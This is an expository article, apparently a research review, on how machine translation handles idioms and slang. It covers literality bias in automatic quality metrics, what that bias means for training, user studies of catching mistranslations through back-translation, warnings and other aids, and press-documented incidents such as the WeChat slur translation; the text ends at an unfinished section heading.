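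The software could ask the user what was meant or show the alternative translations. *FairTranslate* (2025) argues for showing the alternatives when gender is unclear. Given the English word "nurse" and no other clue, a system should offer "infirmier" for a man, "infirmière" for a woman and an inclusive form such as "infirmier.ière".

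## Why automatic quality scores can favour literal translations

Software that produces several translations of a sentence may use an automatic quality score to choose one. Many scoring systems rate a word-for-word translation of an idiom above a correct idiomatic one, a tendency researchers call literality bias. For example, a French speaker would translate "I have other fish to fry today" as "J'ai d'autres chats à fouetter aujourd'hui", which literally means "I have other cats to whip today". A system with this bias would give a higher score to a French sentence about frying fish. In October 2026, Marmonier and colleagues reported finding the bias in most of the 21 systems they tested.

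### How a translation gets its score

Older measures such as BLEU only compare wording. Newer ones are neural networks trained to predict human ratings from the source sentence and the translation, sometimes with a reference translation as well. The ratings come from WMT, where for years raters have judged machine translations, either by giving one overall score or by marking each error and how serious it is.

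The two main families are COMET and MetricX. A COMET model uses a multilingual encoder to turn the texts into vectors, then calculates a score from them, where higher is better. COMETKiwi, the quality estimation (QE) version, needs no reference. XCOMET also marks the words it classes as errors. Google's MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, so lower is better.

An LLM can also score translations without special training. Marmonier and colleagues gave LLMs English texts with their translations and asked them to score each translation from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar").

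Developers use automatic quality scores to pick the best of several outputs, to remove poor translations from training data and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Translation companies can use them to decide which texts a person should check. How common these uses are is partly a trade secret, but Marmonier and colleagues infer from company research and industry reports that they are growing.

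Suppose a scoring system gives the literal translation of a sentence a hypothetical 84 out of 100 and the idiomatic translation 78. A company that sends translations scoring below 80 to a human translator would publish the literal one unchecked and pay someone to review the idiomatic one, which is correct.

### Literal and idiomatic versions compared

Marmonier and colleagues gave each of their 163 English sentences two translations, one literal and one with an equivalent idiom. The literal French translation of "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly" keeps the flying pigs, while the idiomatic one uses "quand les poules auront des dents" (when hens have teeth). They also joined sentences at random into texts of two to five sentences, 1,200 for each of the nine target languages, bringing the total to 10,963 items.

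They tested eleven conventional scoring systems, all versions of COMET or MetricX, and ten LLMs: five Qwen 3 models, three Gemma 4 models and two Olmo 3 models. For each system and language, they calculated a preference ratio from the average score of the fully literal translations, $\bar{s}_{lit}$, and that of the fully idiomatic ones, $\bar{s}_{idio}$:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\bar{s}_{lit}}{\bar{s}_{idio}}$$

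The fraction is inverted for MetricX because its scores count errors, so a ratio above 1 always means that literal translations scored better. If the invented scores of 84 and 78 were a system's averages, the ratio would be 84/78, or about 1.08, which would indicate a literality bias.

The table shows the ratios for some of the systems in five of the languages. XL and XXL are larger versions of a model, and the LLMs reasoned before answering.

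| System | Arabic | Greek | Spanish | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-23-QE XXL | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid Large | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid XL | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid XXL | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
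| Olmo 3 32B | 1.32 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Only MetricX-24-Hybrid XL, MetricX-24-Hybrid XXL and Gemma 4 31B gave the idiomatic versions better average scores in all nine languages. The direction of a ratio means more than its size, because the systems use different scales. A ratio of averages also doesn't show how often a system scores individual texts wrongly.

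A second test came closer to that question. The researchers took 300 three-sentence texts per language and made four versions of each, with none, one, two or all three of the sentences translated literally. A good scoring system should rank the four versions from most to least idiomatic. Four versions make six pairs, and if no scores tie, Kendall's τ measures the ranking as

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{6}$$

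A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and five correct pairs out of six score 0.67. Gemma 4 31B averaged above 0.9 in seven languages, 0.81 in Italian and 0.72 in Greek. MetricX-24-Hybrid XXL reached 0.96 in Russian but 0.39 in French and 0.36 in Arabic, where it put roughly two pairs out of three in the right order. On average, it scores idiomatic translations higher, but its score for a particular French paragraph is much less dependable.

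The 10,963 items reuse the same 163 sentences, and seven of the languages have only 15 each, so a few unusual idioms could affect a language's result. Every idiom in the test is used figuratively, so a judge that rewarded any loose translation would do well here but badly on a sentence about someone literally kicking a bucket. Because every correct version uses an idiom, the test doesn't measure how the systems score a plain paraphrase such as "he was suddenly gone".

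### Where the bias comes from

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, used the same sentences to find an automatic measure of how literal a translation is. One of the best was the similarity between the English text and its translation, as measured with LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. The literal version was closer to the English about 99% of the time.

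COMET uses a different encoder from LaBSE, but a scoring system that relies on similar vectors would initially favour literal wording, and its training on human ratings would have to correct for this. Most of those ratings are of ordinary text such as news, where a translation that closely matches the source is usually good. As with translation models, the training data contains few idioms, so the system can predict the ratings well on average without learning to handle idioms.

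The differences between systems fit this explanation. MetricX-24 has much less bias than MetricX-23, although both come in the same sizes. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that the newer generation learned from more error annotations, or that it benefited from training both with and without references. Larger versions also tended to do better, presumably because they had memorised more idioms. But Olmo 3 32B did not do well despite its size, and its training data covered languages other than English far less than Qwen's or Gemma's did. The study included too few models from each family to separate these causes.

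Reasoning did not reliably help either. It slightly strengthened Gemma 4 31B's preference for idiomatic versions, but it raised the small Qwen3 8B's ratio in Greek from 1.94 to 2.30. If a model has not learned a Greek idiom, longer reasoning about the English one can't produce it.

### How well scores agree with people

Yang and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of their 900 Chinese–English translations. A translation with no idiom error counted as 0, and the rest were rated 1 to 3 by the severity of the error. They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship.

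The highest correlation with the human ratings was 0.48, for MetricX-23 when it had a reference and saw only the words that translated the idiom. That score accounted for about 23% of the variation in the ratings. On the full text, the best result was 0.39, for COMET with a reference. The correlations for the three QE systems were between 0.09 and 0.15. Part of the mismatch with the human ratings is unavoidable, because people rated only the idiom, while a score for the full text also reflects other mistakes. But when given a good and a bad translation of the same Chinese text, the QE systems gave the good one a better score only 58% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

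Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert errors into correct translations. When it made an idiom literal, the QE systems scored the correct translation higher in 65% to 73% of cases. This seems to contradict the bias towards literal translations that Marmonier and colleagues found in COMETKiwi and MetricX-23. However, in their study, versions of the same size as those Yang and colleagues tested favoured idiomatic translations only for Chinese. The two studies also translated in opposite directions.

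To catch idiom errors directly, Yang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 on 450 translations from older systems and tested them on 400 from newer ones. The best detector had a macro F1 of 0.68. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged translations that really are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong translations that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

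Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for bad translations and the F1 for good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of 400 translations are wrong and the detector flags 150, of which 90 really are wrong. Precision and recall are both 0.6, so the F1 for bad translations is 0.60. The detector correctly passes 190 of the 250 good translations, for an F1 of 0.76, and the average is 0.68. A detector with this score could miss 60 errors and raise 60 false alarms. The actual detector still beat the QE systems, which scored 0.46 to 0.50, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt, which scored 0.63. It could help an editor decide what to read first, but it is not accurate enough to replace the editor.

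Similar problems appear outside these idiom tests. A manual review in *Omnilingual MT* found that automatic scores tended to be higher for literal translations and gave too little weight to register. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), every scoring method tested rated machine translations of literature above human ones, but when readers agreed with each other, they usually preferred the human version. This result doesn't establish that literalness was the reason, but it supports a warning from Marmonier and colleagues that a skilled translator's work could score below a poor machine translation, which matters if a client uses the scores to judge the translator.

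### The judges nobody tested on these idioms

Marmonier and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights. They left out MetricX-25, which Google has not released, and the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which many people use as judges. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about the strongest judges available. Gemma 4 31B did well despite being much smaller than the leading models, so those models would probably do well too, at least in languages with plenty of training data.

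GPT-4o, an older closed model, did well on a broader test. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,530 human ratings of translations between Chinese and English, covering social media, culturally specific expressions, poetry and literature. For Chinese into English, they measured how often each scoring method agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better. GPT-4o agreed on 87% of the pairs, COMETKiwi on 51%, and MetricX-24 XL, run without a reference translation, on 49%. MetricX-24 XL had favoured the idiomatic versions in the test by Marmonier and colleagues, so recognising a standard idiom is evidently not enough for judging slang or a poem.

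The prompt also affected how closely the judge agreed with people. On a combined measure of agreement, GPT-4o scored 77 out of 100 when prompted for a single rating, but 47 when prompted to identify and count errors. Marmonier and colleagues used one style of prompt, which didn't mention idioms. Li, Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt that names the idiom and tells the judge to give 1 point out of 5 to a translation that conveys only the idiom's literal meaning. That should reduce the bias towards literal translations if the judge can interpret the idiom correctly. It may misinterpret recent slang, and in the test by Tian and colleagues, a judge that could search the web agreed with people more closely.

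### Whether biased scores make models more literal

A biased score could influence a translation model through its training data. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 translations of each selected text, and the one MetricX-24 scored highest was used for training. A metric biased towards literal translations could select a literal version even if the other 127 were idiomatic.

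Reinforcement learning can also make a model favour literal translations. In the method described earlier, a model makes eight attempts at a sentence, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are literal and score 84, and four are idiomatic and score 78. The average is 81 and the standard deviation is 3, so the literal attempts get an advantage of +1 and the idiomatic ones −1. Training then makes the literal version more likely. Scores of 81.1 and 80.9 would produce the same advantages, so a small but consistent bias can affect training as much as a large one when the attempts differ in nothing else.

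Developers use potentially biased scoring systems as training rewards. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), for example, used the 2023 version of COMETKiwi. In the idiom test, that version's XL model favoured literal translations in eight of the nine languages, and its XXL model did so in four.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of the process, but nobody appears to have shown that a biased score makes a model translate idioms more literally. In *ExTrans* (2025), removing COMETKiwi from the reward lowered the model's COMETKiwi score from 74.23 to 60.32, which shows that the reward affects what a model writes. In *TAPO* (2026), a model trained with XCOMET learned to copy the source text unchanged because copying often earned a high score. The closest parallel is *Watching the Watchers* (2024), which found that most QE systems penalise feminine word forms and that this bias can affect both data filtering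 and the choice between translations.

Developers can also combine scores so that one offsets another's weakness. TranslateGemma's reward included the XXL version of MetricX-24, which favoured idiomatic translations in the idiom test, and an LLM judge that penalised wording a native speaker would not use. The reward described in Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) covers idiomatic usage and cultural fit as well as accuracy.

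So far, newer models seem to translate less literally than older ones. In the study that used LaBSE, Marmonier and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 (free) to 1 (literal) and applied it to general texts in 54 target languages and regional varieties. Human translations averaged 0.58, Gemma 4 31B 0.59 and the older NLLB models, with their usual beam search, about 0.62. If biased scores are pushing models towards literal translation, other changes have outweighed that effect in at least some models. The averages could still hide overly literal translations of idioms, because idioms make up only a small part of ordinary text.

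## How users miss, notice and repair a wrong meaning

Automatic scores miss many wrong meanings, so the people in a conversation often have to catch them. This is hard because the sender can't read the translation and the recipient can't read the original. The recipient can tell that something has gone wrong if the translation is nonsense, but a fluent sentence gives no sign of an error. If someone writes "Break a leg!" to a foreign colleague before a presentation and the software translates it word for word, the colleague reads a wish for an injury. The colleague may suspect the software, or may decide that the sender is being nasty.

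### Nineteen conversations through Google Translate

In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) had pairs of volunteers act out 19 text chats in which a mistake could matter. A tenant asked a landlord for repairs, a cleaner discussed safety with a client, or a parent interviewed a nanny. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog (five chats each) or Igbo (four). Google Translate, then an NMT system, translated every message, and neither person saw the other's original words. The researchers then interviewed the participants and showed them the originals beside the translations. Of the 628 messages, 236 had caused a misunderstanding or needed correcting.

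People took smoothness as a sign of accuracy. In one chat, the parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about experience with allergies and EpiPen training. The Igbo speaker playing the nanny understood from the translation that the child was stubborn, and replied "I can handle them". The parent took this as a yes and moved on. At the start of the interview, the Igbo speaker said he had understood everything. Robertson and Díaz describe such unnoticed errors as rare, though they could count only those that the interviews revealed.

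Untranslated words and obvious nonsense usually made people suspect the software. When "I have something to tell you" came out as "self-interest to talk", the English speaker blamed the translation. Later in the same chat he read "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling" and thought the tone was the tenant's own. The tenant had asked, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?" In another chat, a Spanish speaker found the messages he received "abrupt", "demanding" and even "flirtatious". An Igbo speaker who received a badly translated question thought the other person was tired of the conversation and wanted him to go away.

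When a message confused them, participants ignored the confusing part 60 times, guessed its meaning 21 times and asked for clarification 20 times. Ignoring and guessing kept the chat moving but could hide the problem. One Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, but the translation read "I have a night time". The partner took this to mean he was willing to work nights and carried on. Since the reply seemed relevant, the sender had no reason to think he had been misunderstood.

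Asking for clarification was also difficult, because translation quality often differed between the two directions. The person receiving the better translations could find the questions puzzling because they didn't know how badly their own messages were being translated.

Some participants tried to prevent errors. Many already believed that translation software handles long sentences, misspellings and idioms badly, but they found it hard to avoid figurative language in a casual chat. The software translated "standing water" into Farsi using the verb for a person standing up. Simplifying a message could also make it ruder. An English speaker who would normally have written "can you please clean the building for me" kept shortening his request until it became "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow", which stated the facts more clearly but sounded like an order.

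The study may understate the trouble that idioms cause, because the people writing in the other languages also knew English and could sometimes guess the original phrase behind a literal rendering. On the other hand, participants were role-playing and had no home or job at stake, so they may have let more errors pass than they would in real life. The chats took place in 2021, before people commonly used LLMs to translate. Today's models probably leave fewer words untranslated and write fewer garbled sentences, so errors should be rarer, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

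### Who gets the blame

An odd message can make its writer seem careless or unintelligent as well as rude. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2014) tested in a laboratory experiment whether people are more forgiving when they think software is involved (*How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations*). The researchers paired 32 English speakers with Mandarin speakers who also knew English. Each pair had to reproduce a route on a map by exchanging text messages.

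The researchers told half of the English speakers that their partner was writing in English, and the other half that software was translating from Chinese. Within each group, half of the partners actually wrote in English and half in Chinese, so the researchers could separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the translation. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Believed that the partner wrote in English | Believed that software translated |
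|---|---|---|
| Blamed the partner for misunderstandings | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| Positive impression of the partner | 4.42 | 5.21 |
| Would work together again (partner really wrote in English) | 3.27 | 4.97 |
| Would work together again (software really translated) | 4.00 | 4.02 |

People who believed that translation software was in use blamed their partner less and liked them more, though blame was low in both groups. This belief made people more willing to work together again only when no software was actually used. Gao and colleagues suspect that these participants had expected clumsy machine output and were pleasantly surprised by their partner's imperfect English. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each of the four combinations of belief and actual software use included only about eight English speakers.

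The results give platforms a reason to label translated messages. But a label may not be enough, since the participants in Robertson and Díaz's chats knew that software was translating and still took "hurry up" personally. In the 2014 experiment, glaring errors reminded people that software was translating. Fluent LLM translations give no such reminder, so a label could matter more today, or readers could forget the label.

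### Relying on a translation for lack of anything better

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors had to help a Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the building. They read four of her messages in Spanish and English, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The second and third translations contained errors.

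Some errors were awkward but harmless, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. Others read well enough but suggested the wrong picture. "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", and the right picture showed a decorated floor. The English version was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which better suited the other picture, a wall covered in sticky notes.

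Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the awkward wording but missed the misleading translations. Those with none did not reliably notice even the awkward wording, although English speakers had spotted it when the researchers prepared the test. This result is less certain because only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and each saw one kind of error.

Misleading translations led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but did not make them noticeably less confident. They were already less confident than fluent Spanish speakers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that they relied on the translation because they had no other way to decide, not because they were sure it was right. After a wrong answer, participants more often tried comparing the Spanish with the English, which didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish.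 A general warning that translation software makes mistakes would probably not help them much either, because they would still need a way to check the translation.

Awkward wording also discouraged people from using the system again at least as much as errors that kept them from answering correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, their willingness to use it again averaged 2.81 after awkward translations, 2.90 after misleading ones and 3.00 after fluent errors that did no harm. The differences are small, but they suggest that a developer could gain users' trust by improving fluency without improving accuracy.

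The researchers sampled some of their translation errors from LLMs, including GPT-4, so their findings depend less on older systems than the findings from the 2021 chats do. However, they chose simple sentences about museum exhibits and did not set out to test idioms.

### What people tried on Xiaohongshu

People who test a translation system themselves may choose examples that reveal little about its everyday performance. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, introduced LLM translation on 18 January 2025, days after a possible American ban on TikTok had brought it many new English-speaking users. Sui He analysed 6,723 comments on 11 official posts about the feature in *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026). Two LLMs sorted the comments and agreed on 4,519. Of these, 3,045 expressed an opinion (78% of them positive) and 679 were attempts to try out the feature.

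Among the 136 of these attempts that were examined closely, the largest group used ordinary language, but in English and Chinese this was mainly greetings, names such as KFC and single words such as "abandon". Other users tried internet slang, including "xswl", an abbreviation for "I'm dying of laughter". Many tried codes. The system turned the numbers "73 76 79 86 69 89 79 85" into "I LOVE YOU", and a row of circles into a well-known Chinese saying about a spark starting a prairie fire. Few people tried a complex sentence or a longer everyday exchange.

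Someone who writes a coded message can check its translation because they already know what it means, but they may have no way to check a translation from a language they can't read. Sui He worries that success with codes could persuade people to trust the system with ordinary conversation. That is plausible, but the comments show only what people tried and how they reacted, and one of the official posts had invited coded messages by using a row of symbols in its title. The complaints were mostly about missing buttons and similar faults, which users can see. Having few complaints about wrong meanings would therefore be weak evidence that the meanings were right.

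### Why back-translation can hide a literal rendering

In back-translation, the software translates the message and then translates the result back into the original language, so that the sender can compare it with what they wrote. This can reveal a missing "not" or a wrong number. With idioms, however, it can make a bad translation look right or a good one look wrong.

Take "I have other fish to fry today" and its French equivalent about whipping cats once more. This constructed example shows what might come back:

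| French translation | Back-translation by a literal system | Back-translation by a system that knows the French idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (fish to fry) | "I have other fish to fry today" | "I have other fish to fry today" |
| Idiomatic (cats to whip) | "I have other cats to whip today" | "I have other fish to fry today" |

Back-translation returns the literal French version to perfect English, because translating its words one by one restores the original idiom. If the system translates literally, only the correct French version looks wrong, but if the system is better, both versions look fine and the sender can't tell them apart. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated manuals for farm machinery, cites early research that found this problem with "tit for tat". An LLM could make the problem worse if the user asks for the back-translation in the same chat, because the original sentence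 is still in the model's context and the model may repeat its wording.

A good back-translation is weak evidence that a particular sentence was translated correctly, which is what a user needs to know before sending it. According to the research that *INVAR-Agri* reviews, back-translation scores can help rank whole systems if they measure meaning, but they agree poorly with human ratings of individual sentences.

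Experiments on whether back-translation helps users have had mixed results. In *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, Zouhar and Bojar (2019) had Czech speakers write questions in German, which they didn't speak, for situations such as contacting computer support. Back-translation worked well for them, at least with translation systems of middling quality. In a larger experiment with English speakers writing in Czech and Estonian, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) found that it made people more confident without improving their translations. Both experiments predate the widespread use of LLMs for translation, but back-translation still hides a mistranslated idiom whenever the literal rendering turns back into the original phrase.

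Even when a back-translation reveals a change, the sender has to notice it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people English texts beside versions that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. ChatGPT-4 had actually simplified the texts, and for some participants a researcher had restored much of the lost content. With simple stories, people rated the fuller versions 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With philosophical passages by Marcus Aurelius, the difference was only 0.02, although the simplified versions had lost far more of the original wording. This shows that people don't always notice lost content, even when both versions are in their own language. The experiment used only two texts of each kind, so it can't show at what point a text becomes too hard to compare.

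### Four aids compared

In the most direct comparison of these aids, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants saw 20 sentences with Spanish translations, half of which were good enough to share. They decided first without help and then with one of four aids:

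- Error highlights marked suspicious words in the Spanish text, using XCOMET.
- An LLM explanation assessed the translation in one or two English sentences.
- A back-translation showed the Spanish text in English again.
- A question table listed questions about the original, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation. Colours showed whether the answers matched.

Besides counting correct decisions, the researchers gave credit for justified confidence. If $c_e$ is a participant's confidence in decision $e$, from 1 to 5, and $s_e$ is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the score over $n$ decisions is

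$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} s_e \frac{c_e}{5}$$

A wrong decision subtracts 1 from the sum if made with full confidence, but only 0.2 if made very hesitantly. The table shows the results after participants saw the aid.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 0.24 | 10.0% | 25.6% |
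| LLM explanation | 69.3% | 0.35 | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 0.39 | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 0.49 | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights were hard to use because they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read. The question table did best, but its lead over back-translation in correct decisions could be due to chance. Its users had also scored higher than the highlights group before seeing any aid. Even with the table, people got nearly a quarter of the decisions wrong, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing. Most groups were better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

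Of the aids, LLM explanations most often led people to abandon a correct decision. But users rated them 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as back-translation and the question table, so users' ratings are a poor way to choose between aids. The explanations came from Llama 3, and a newer model might assess translations more accurately but also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

The researchers used translations with errors planted in them, such as changes that could mislead someone about health advice, so their ranking may not hold for idioms. The question table relies on back-translation and should have the same blind spot. If "fish to fry" returns unchanged, the two answers will match and the table will show agreement. An LLM explanation could in principle say that a French reader would think of actual fish, which makes it the more promising aid for idioms despite its weaker result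 here. That advantage still needs testing. (In a separate study with physicians, back-translation caught critical errors in medication instructions more often than quality estimation did.)

### Warnings in chat

A warning can alert users to a mistranslation without requiring them to compare anything. *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication* (Li, Suzuki and colleagues, 2023) collected about 1,860 responses to simulated chats in English, Chinese and Japanese. Participants read messages from a scripted foreign partner and chose their replies from three options. They went through each chat twice, once with warnings about mistranslations and once without.

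About 70% of participants found the warnings helpful. Some English and Chinese speakers said the warnings helped them recognise that an odd expression was an error and not humour or slang. The effect of language was clearest in Japanese. Without warnings, about 77% of English speakers noticed that the chat contained mistranslations, compared with about 54% of Japanese speakers. Some of the Japanese speakers had mistaken the errors for the omissions that are normal in Japanese.

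The experiment shows what a perfect warning system could achieve, because its warnings were always right. The translation errors were also severe, since the researchers used a very poor translation model and then passed its output through Google Translate twenty times. A real system has to find subtle errors in fluent text. The best detector that Yang and colleagues built for Chinese idioms still made many mistakes, and a warning about a correct translation could itself cause a misunderstanding.

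Errors of tone are particularly hard to catch with the usual automatic scores. The stiff Korean translation of "we can't change what happened in the past", which failed to console the listener, scored 0.895 out of 1 on COMETKiwi, placing it in the top quarter of translations. Haznitrama and Oh compared four automatic scores with their own criteria for meaning, tone and politeness, using translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent model. Depending on the score, 62% to 70% of the lowest-rated quarter of translations met at least nine-tenths of the criteria, while 10% to 12% of the highest-rated quarter met no more than six-tenths. A chat program that warned about the lowest-scoring quarter would mostly interrupt people over good translations and let some cold or rude ones through. The percentages are approximate because an LLM judged whether the translations met the criteria.

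*Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on ordinary users, reports that people dislike it when software hides a doubtful translation and would rather see it with a warning. Numerical quality scores are hard for them to interpret, and they also need to know what to do after a warning.

### Notes, alternatives and questions to the sender

Participants in the warning study wanted more than an alert. Chinese and Japanese speakers especially wanted to know exactly where the error was, and Japanese speakers also wanted alternative translations. Li and colleagues asked participants about these features but did not test them.

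Alternative translations help only a reader who can choose between them. A sender who knows no French can't choose between "tu" and "vous" unless the software explains the difference in English. Alternatives may be more useful to the recipient. Someone who reads "Break a leg!" translated literally into their own language, with the note "or: good luck", can probably work out which meaning fits. They can also see from the note that the strange wording may come from the software, which could protect the sender from blame. But a note on every uncertain phrase would make a chat tiresome to read, and a wrong note could be more convincing than a wrong translation alone.

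Robertson and Díaz suggest dealing with some problems before the message is sent. The software could detect figurative language and offer the sender a plainer wording. A sender who is asked whether "break a leg" means "good luck" here can answer without knowing the other language. This would avoid the weakness of back-translation, as long as the system then translates the approved wording rather than the original idiom. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues included paraphrases of the source text among the aids in their 2021 experiment, and current LLMs should be much better at producing them. The plainer wording would lose some of the message's character, and frequent questions would slow the conversation.

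To make repair easier, Robertson and Díaz also propose a button that marks a message as unclear and shows the mark to both people. In their experiment, participants could mark confusing messages, but only the researchers saw the marks. A set of professionally translated phrases, such as a request to reword the last message, would let people ask for help without risking another mistranslation.

Recipients can ask an LLM what a strange phrase might mean, which was not possible with the systems in the older experiments. This could give them a useful explanation instead of leaving them to guess. But they have to be suspicious enough to ask, and the model may repeat the misreading that produced the translation. Savoldi and colleagues warn that LLMs often sound confident even when they are wrong.

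## Embarrassment and offence in recorded cases

A mistranslated message can embarrass its author, offend its reader, insult a whole group of people or spread false news about somebody. A screenshot is enough to show that an app reported a living man dead, but to learn whether people were embarrassed or offended, somebody has to ask them. Very few of the recorded cases involve an idiom, and almost all come from newspapers and technology sites, which usually print only the wrong output and the company's apology.

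### A term of endearment that came out as "cow"

The Israeli singer Netta Barzilai won the Eurovision Song Contest on 12 May 2018, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu congratulated her on Twitter, writing "Netta, at kapparah amitit". Israel Hayom's *Lost in translation* (2018) explains that "kapparah" is a slang endearment, so the sentence meant "Netta, you are a real darling". Microsoft's software, which supplied Twitter's translations, translated it as "Netta, you're a real cow". *Israel goes wild after Netta wins Eurovision Song Contest* (Bellamy, 2018) reports the same mistranslation and quotes a fan who was delighted that a plus-sized woman had won, which makes "cow" an especially unfortunate error.

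The software misread the slang word rather than translating it literally. Chernick (2018), in *Eurovision 2018*, traces "kapparah" to the Hebrew for atonement and to a ritual before Yom Kippur, so a literal translation would have called Barzilai an atonement. The software instead read the word as "ke-parah", "like a cow", which looks identical in ordinary Hebrew spelling because most vowels are left out. Google Translate made the same mistake with a similar phrase, so the likely cause is the spelling rather than a fault specific to Microsoft. Both systems chose "like a cow" even though the situation ruled out that reading.

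The tweet does not appear to have seriously hurt anyone. Barzilai had shouted the word herself at the end of her winning performance, and politicians of several parties used it to congratulate her. The tweet confused readers who did not know Hebrew, and some wondered whether Netanyahu had insulted her. Hebrew speakers on Twitter told them that he had not. This correction depended on the tweet having a famous author and thousands of bilingual readers, which a private message would have lacked.

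The "cow" tweet is the clearest public case of a slang term causing offence through machine translation. In a more serious case, police arrested a Palestinian man over a mistranslated post that said "good morning". Nobody appears to have documented, with the original words and the output, a public quarrel that began with a literal translation of an idiom such as "break a leg". Such quarrels may still happen, but a literal translation is often strange enough that readers suspect the software, and newspapers rarely report a misunderstanding between two colleagues.

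Some literal translations please people. In Japanese slang, "cheese violence" means an overwhelming amount of cheese. A columnist at PJ Media (2026) was charmed when a Japanese user answered a photograph of an American dish with what X displayed as "Please watch cheese violence". Others are nonsense. Tech-ish (2025), a Kenyan technology site, quotes a post in the Nairobi slang Sheng, mixed with some Kikuyu. Grok's English version ended "You're dazzling them with words!" The Tech-ish writer was annoyed with Grok but took no offence at the person who wrote the post.

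### A slur in a staff chat

In October 2017 Ann James, a Black American theatre director in Shanghai, told her Chinese colleagues in a group chat on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, that she was running late. One colleague's message, which eChinacities quotes in full, was "黑老外还是迟到", or roughly "the black foreigner is still late". James used the app's translation button and read a sentence that called her the N-word.

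In *WeChat Apologizes for Translating 'Black Foreigner' as N-Word*, James told Sixth Tone that she was "just horrified". But she doubted that her colleague would write such a thing, and a friend confirmed that the Chinese term, "hei laowai", was neutral. The colleague was shocked too, and James reassured her that the programming was at fault. The translation insulted a whole group and embarrassed the colleague, but James knew that software was involved and did not blame her.

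The evidence for the WeChat case is unusually good because journalists reproduced the error. *WeChat in Racism Storm, Translates 'Black Foreigner' into N-Word* (That's, 2017) reports that testers found the app sometimes translated the Chinese phrase as "foreigner" or "black foreigner" and sometimes as the slur, particularly beside a negative adjective. Sixth Tone got similar results in its own tests. A press report in the AI Incident Database lists "late", "lazy" and "thief" among the words that triggered the slur. WeChat apologised and removed the translation the same day.

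WeChat said that it used neural machine translation but did not explain how the slur got in. The magazine *That's* noticed that the app usually credited Microsoft for the neutral versions and named no provider for the offensive ones. Microsoft's own translator gave neutral versions of the same phrases. The slur may therefore have come from an engine of WeChat's own, trained on text in which the slur often appeared near negative words.

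If so, the model's attention to the surrounding words, which helps it with idioms, did harm here, because "late" worsened the translation of "black foreigner". According to eChinacities, the Chinese term can itself sound like a slur in a negative context, so the software may have picked up a tone that the phrase sometimes has, though the English word is far stronger. Whether a remark about lateness is friendly or contemptuous also depends on how the colleagues get on, which the sentence doesn't show.

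James asked why the word was in the translator at all. The question is fair, because a developer can block a slur in the output when the source contains none. The error in the next case would have been harder to block this way.

### "Terrorist" in an Instagram profile

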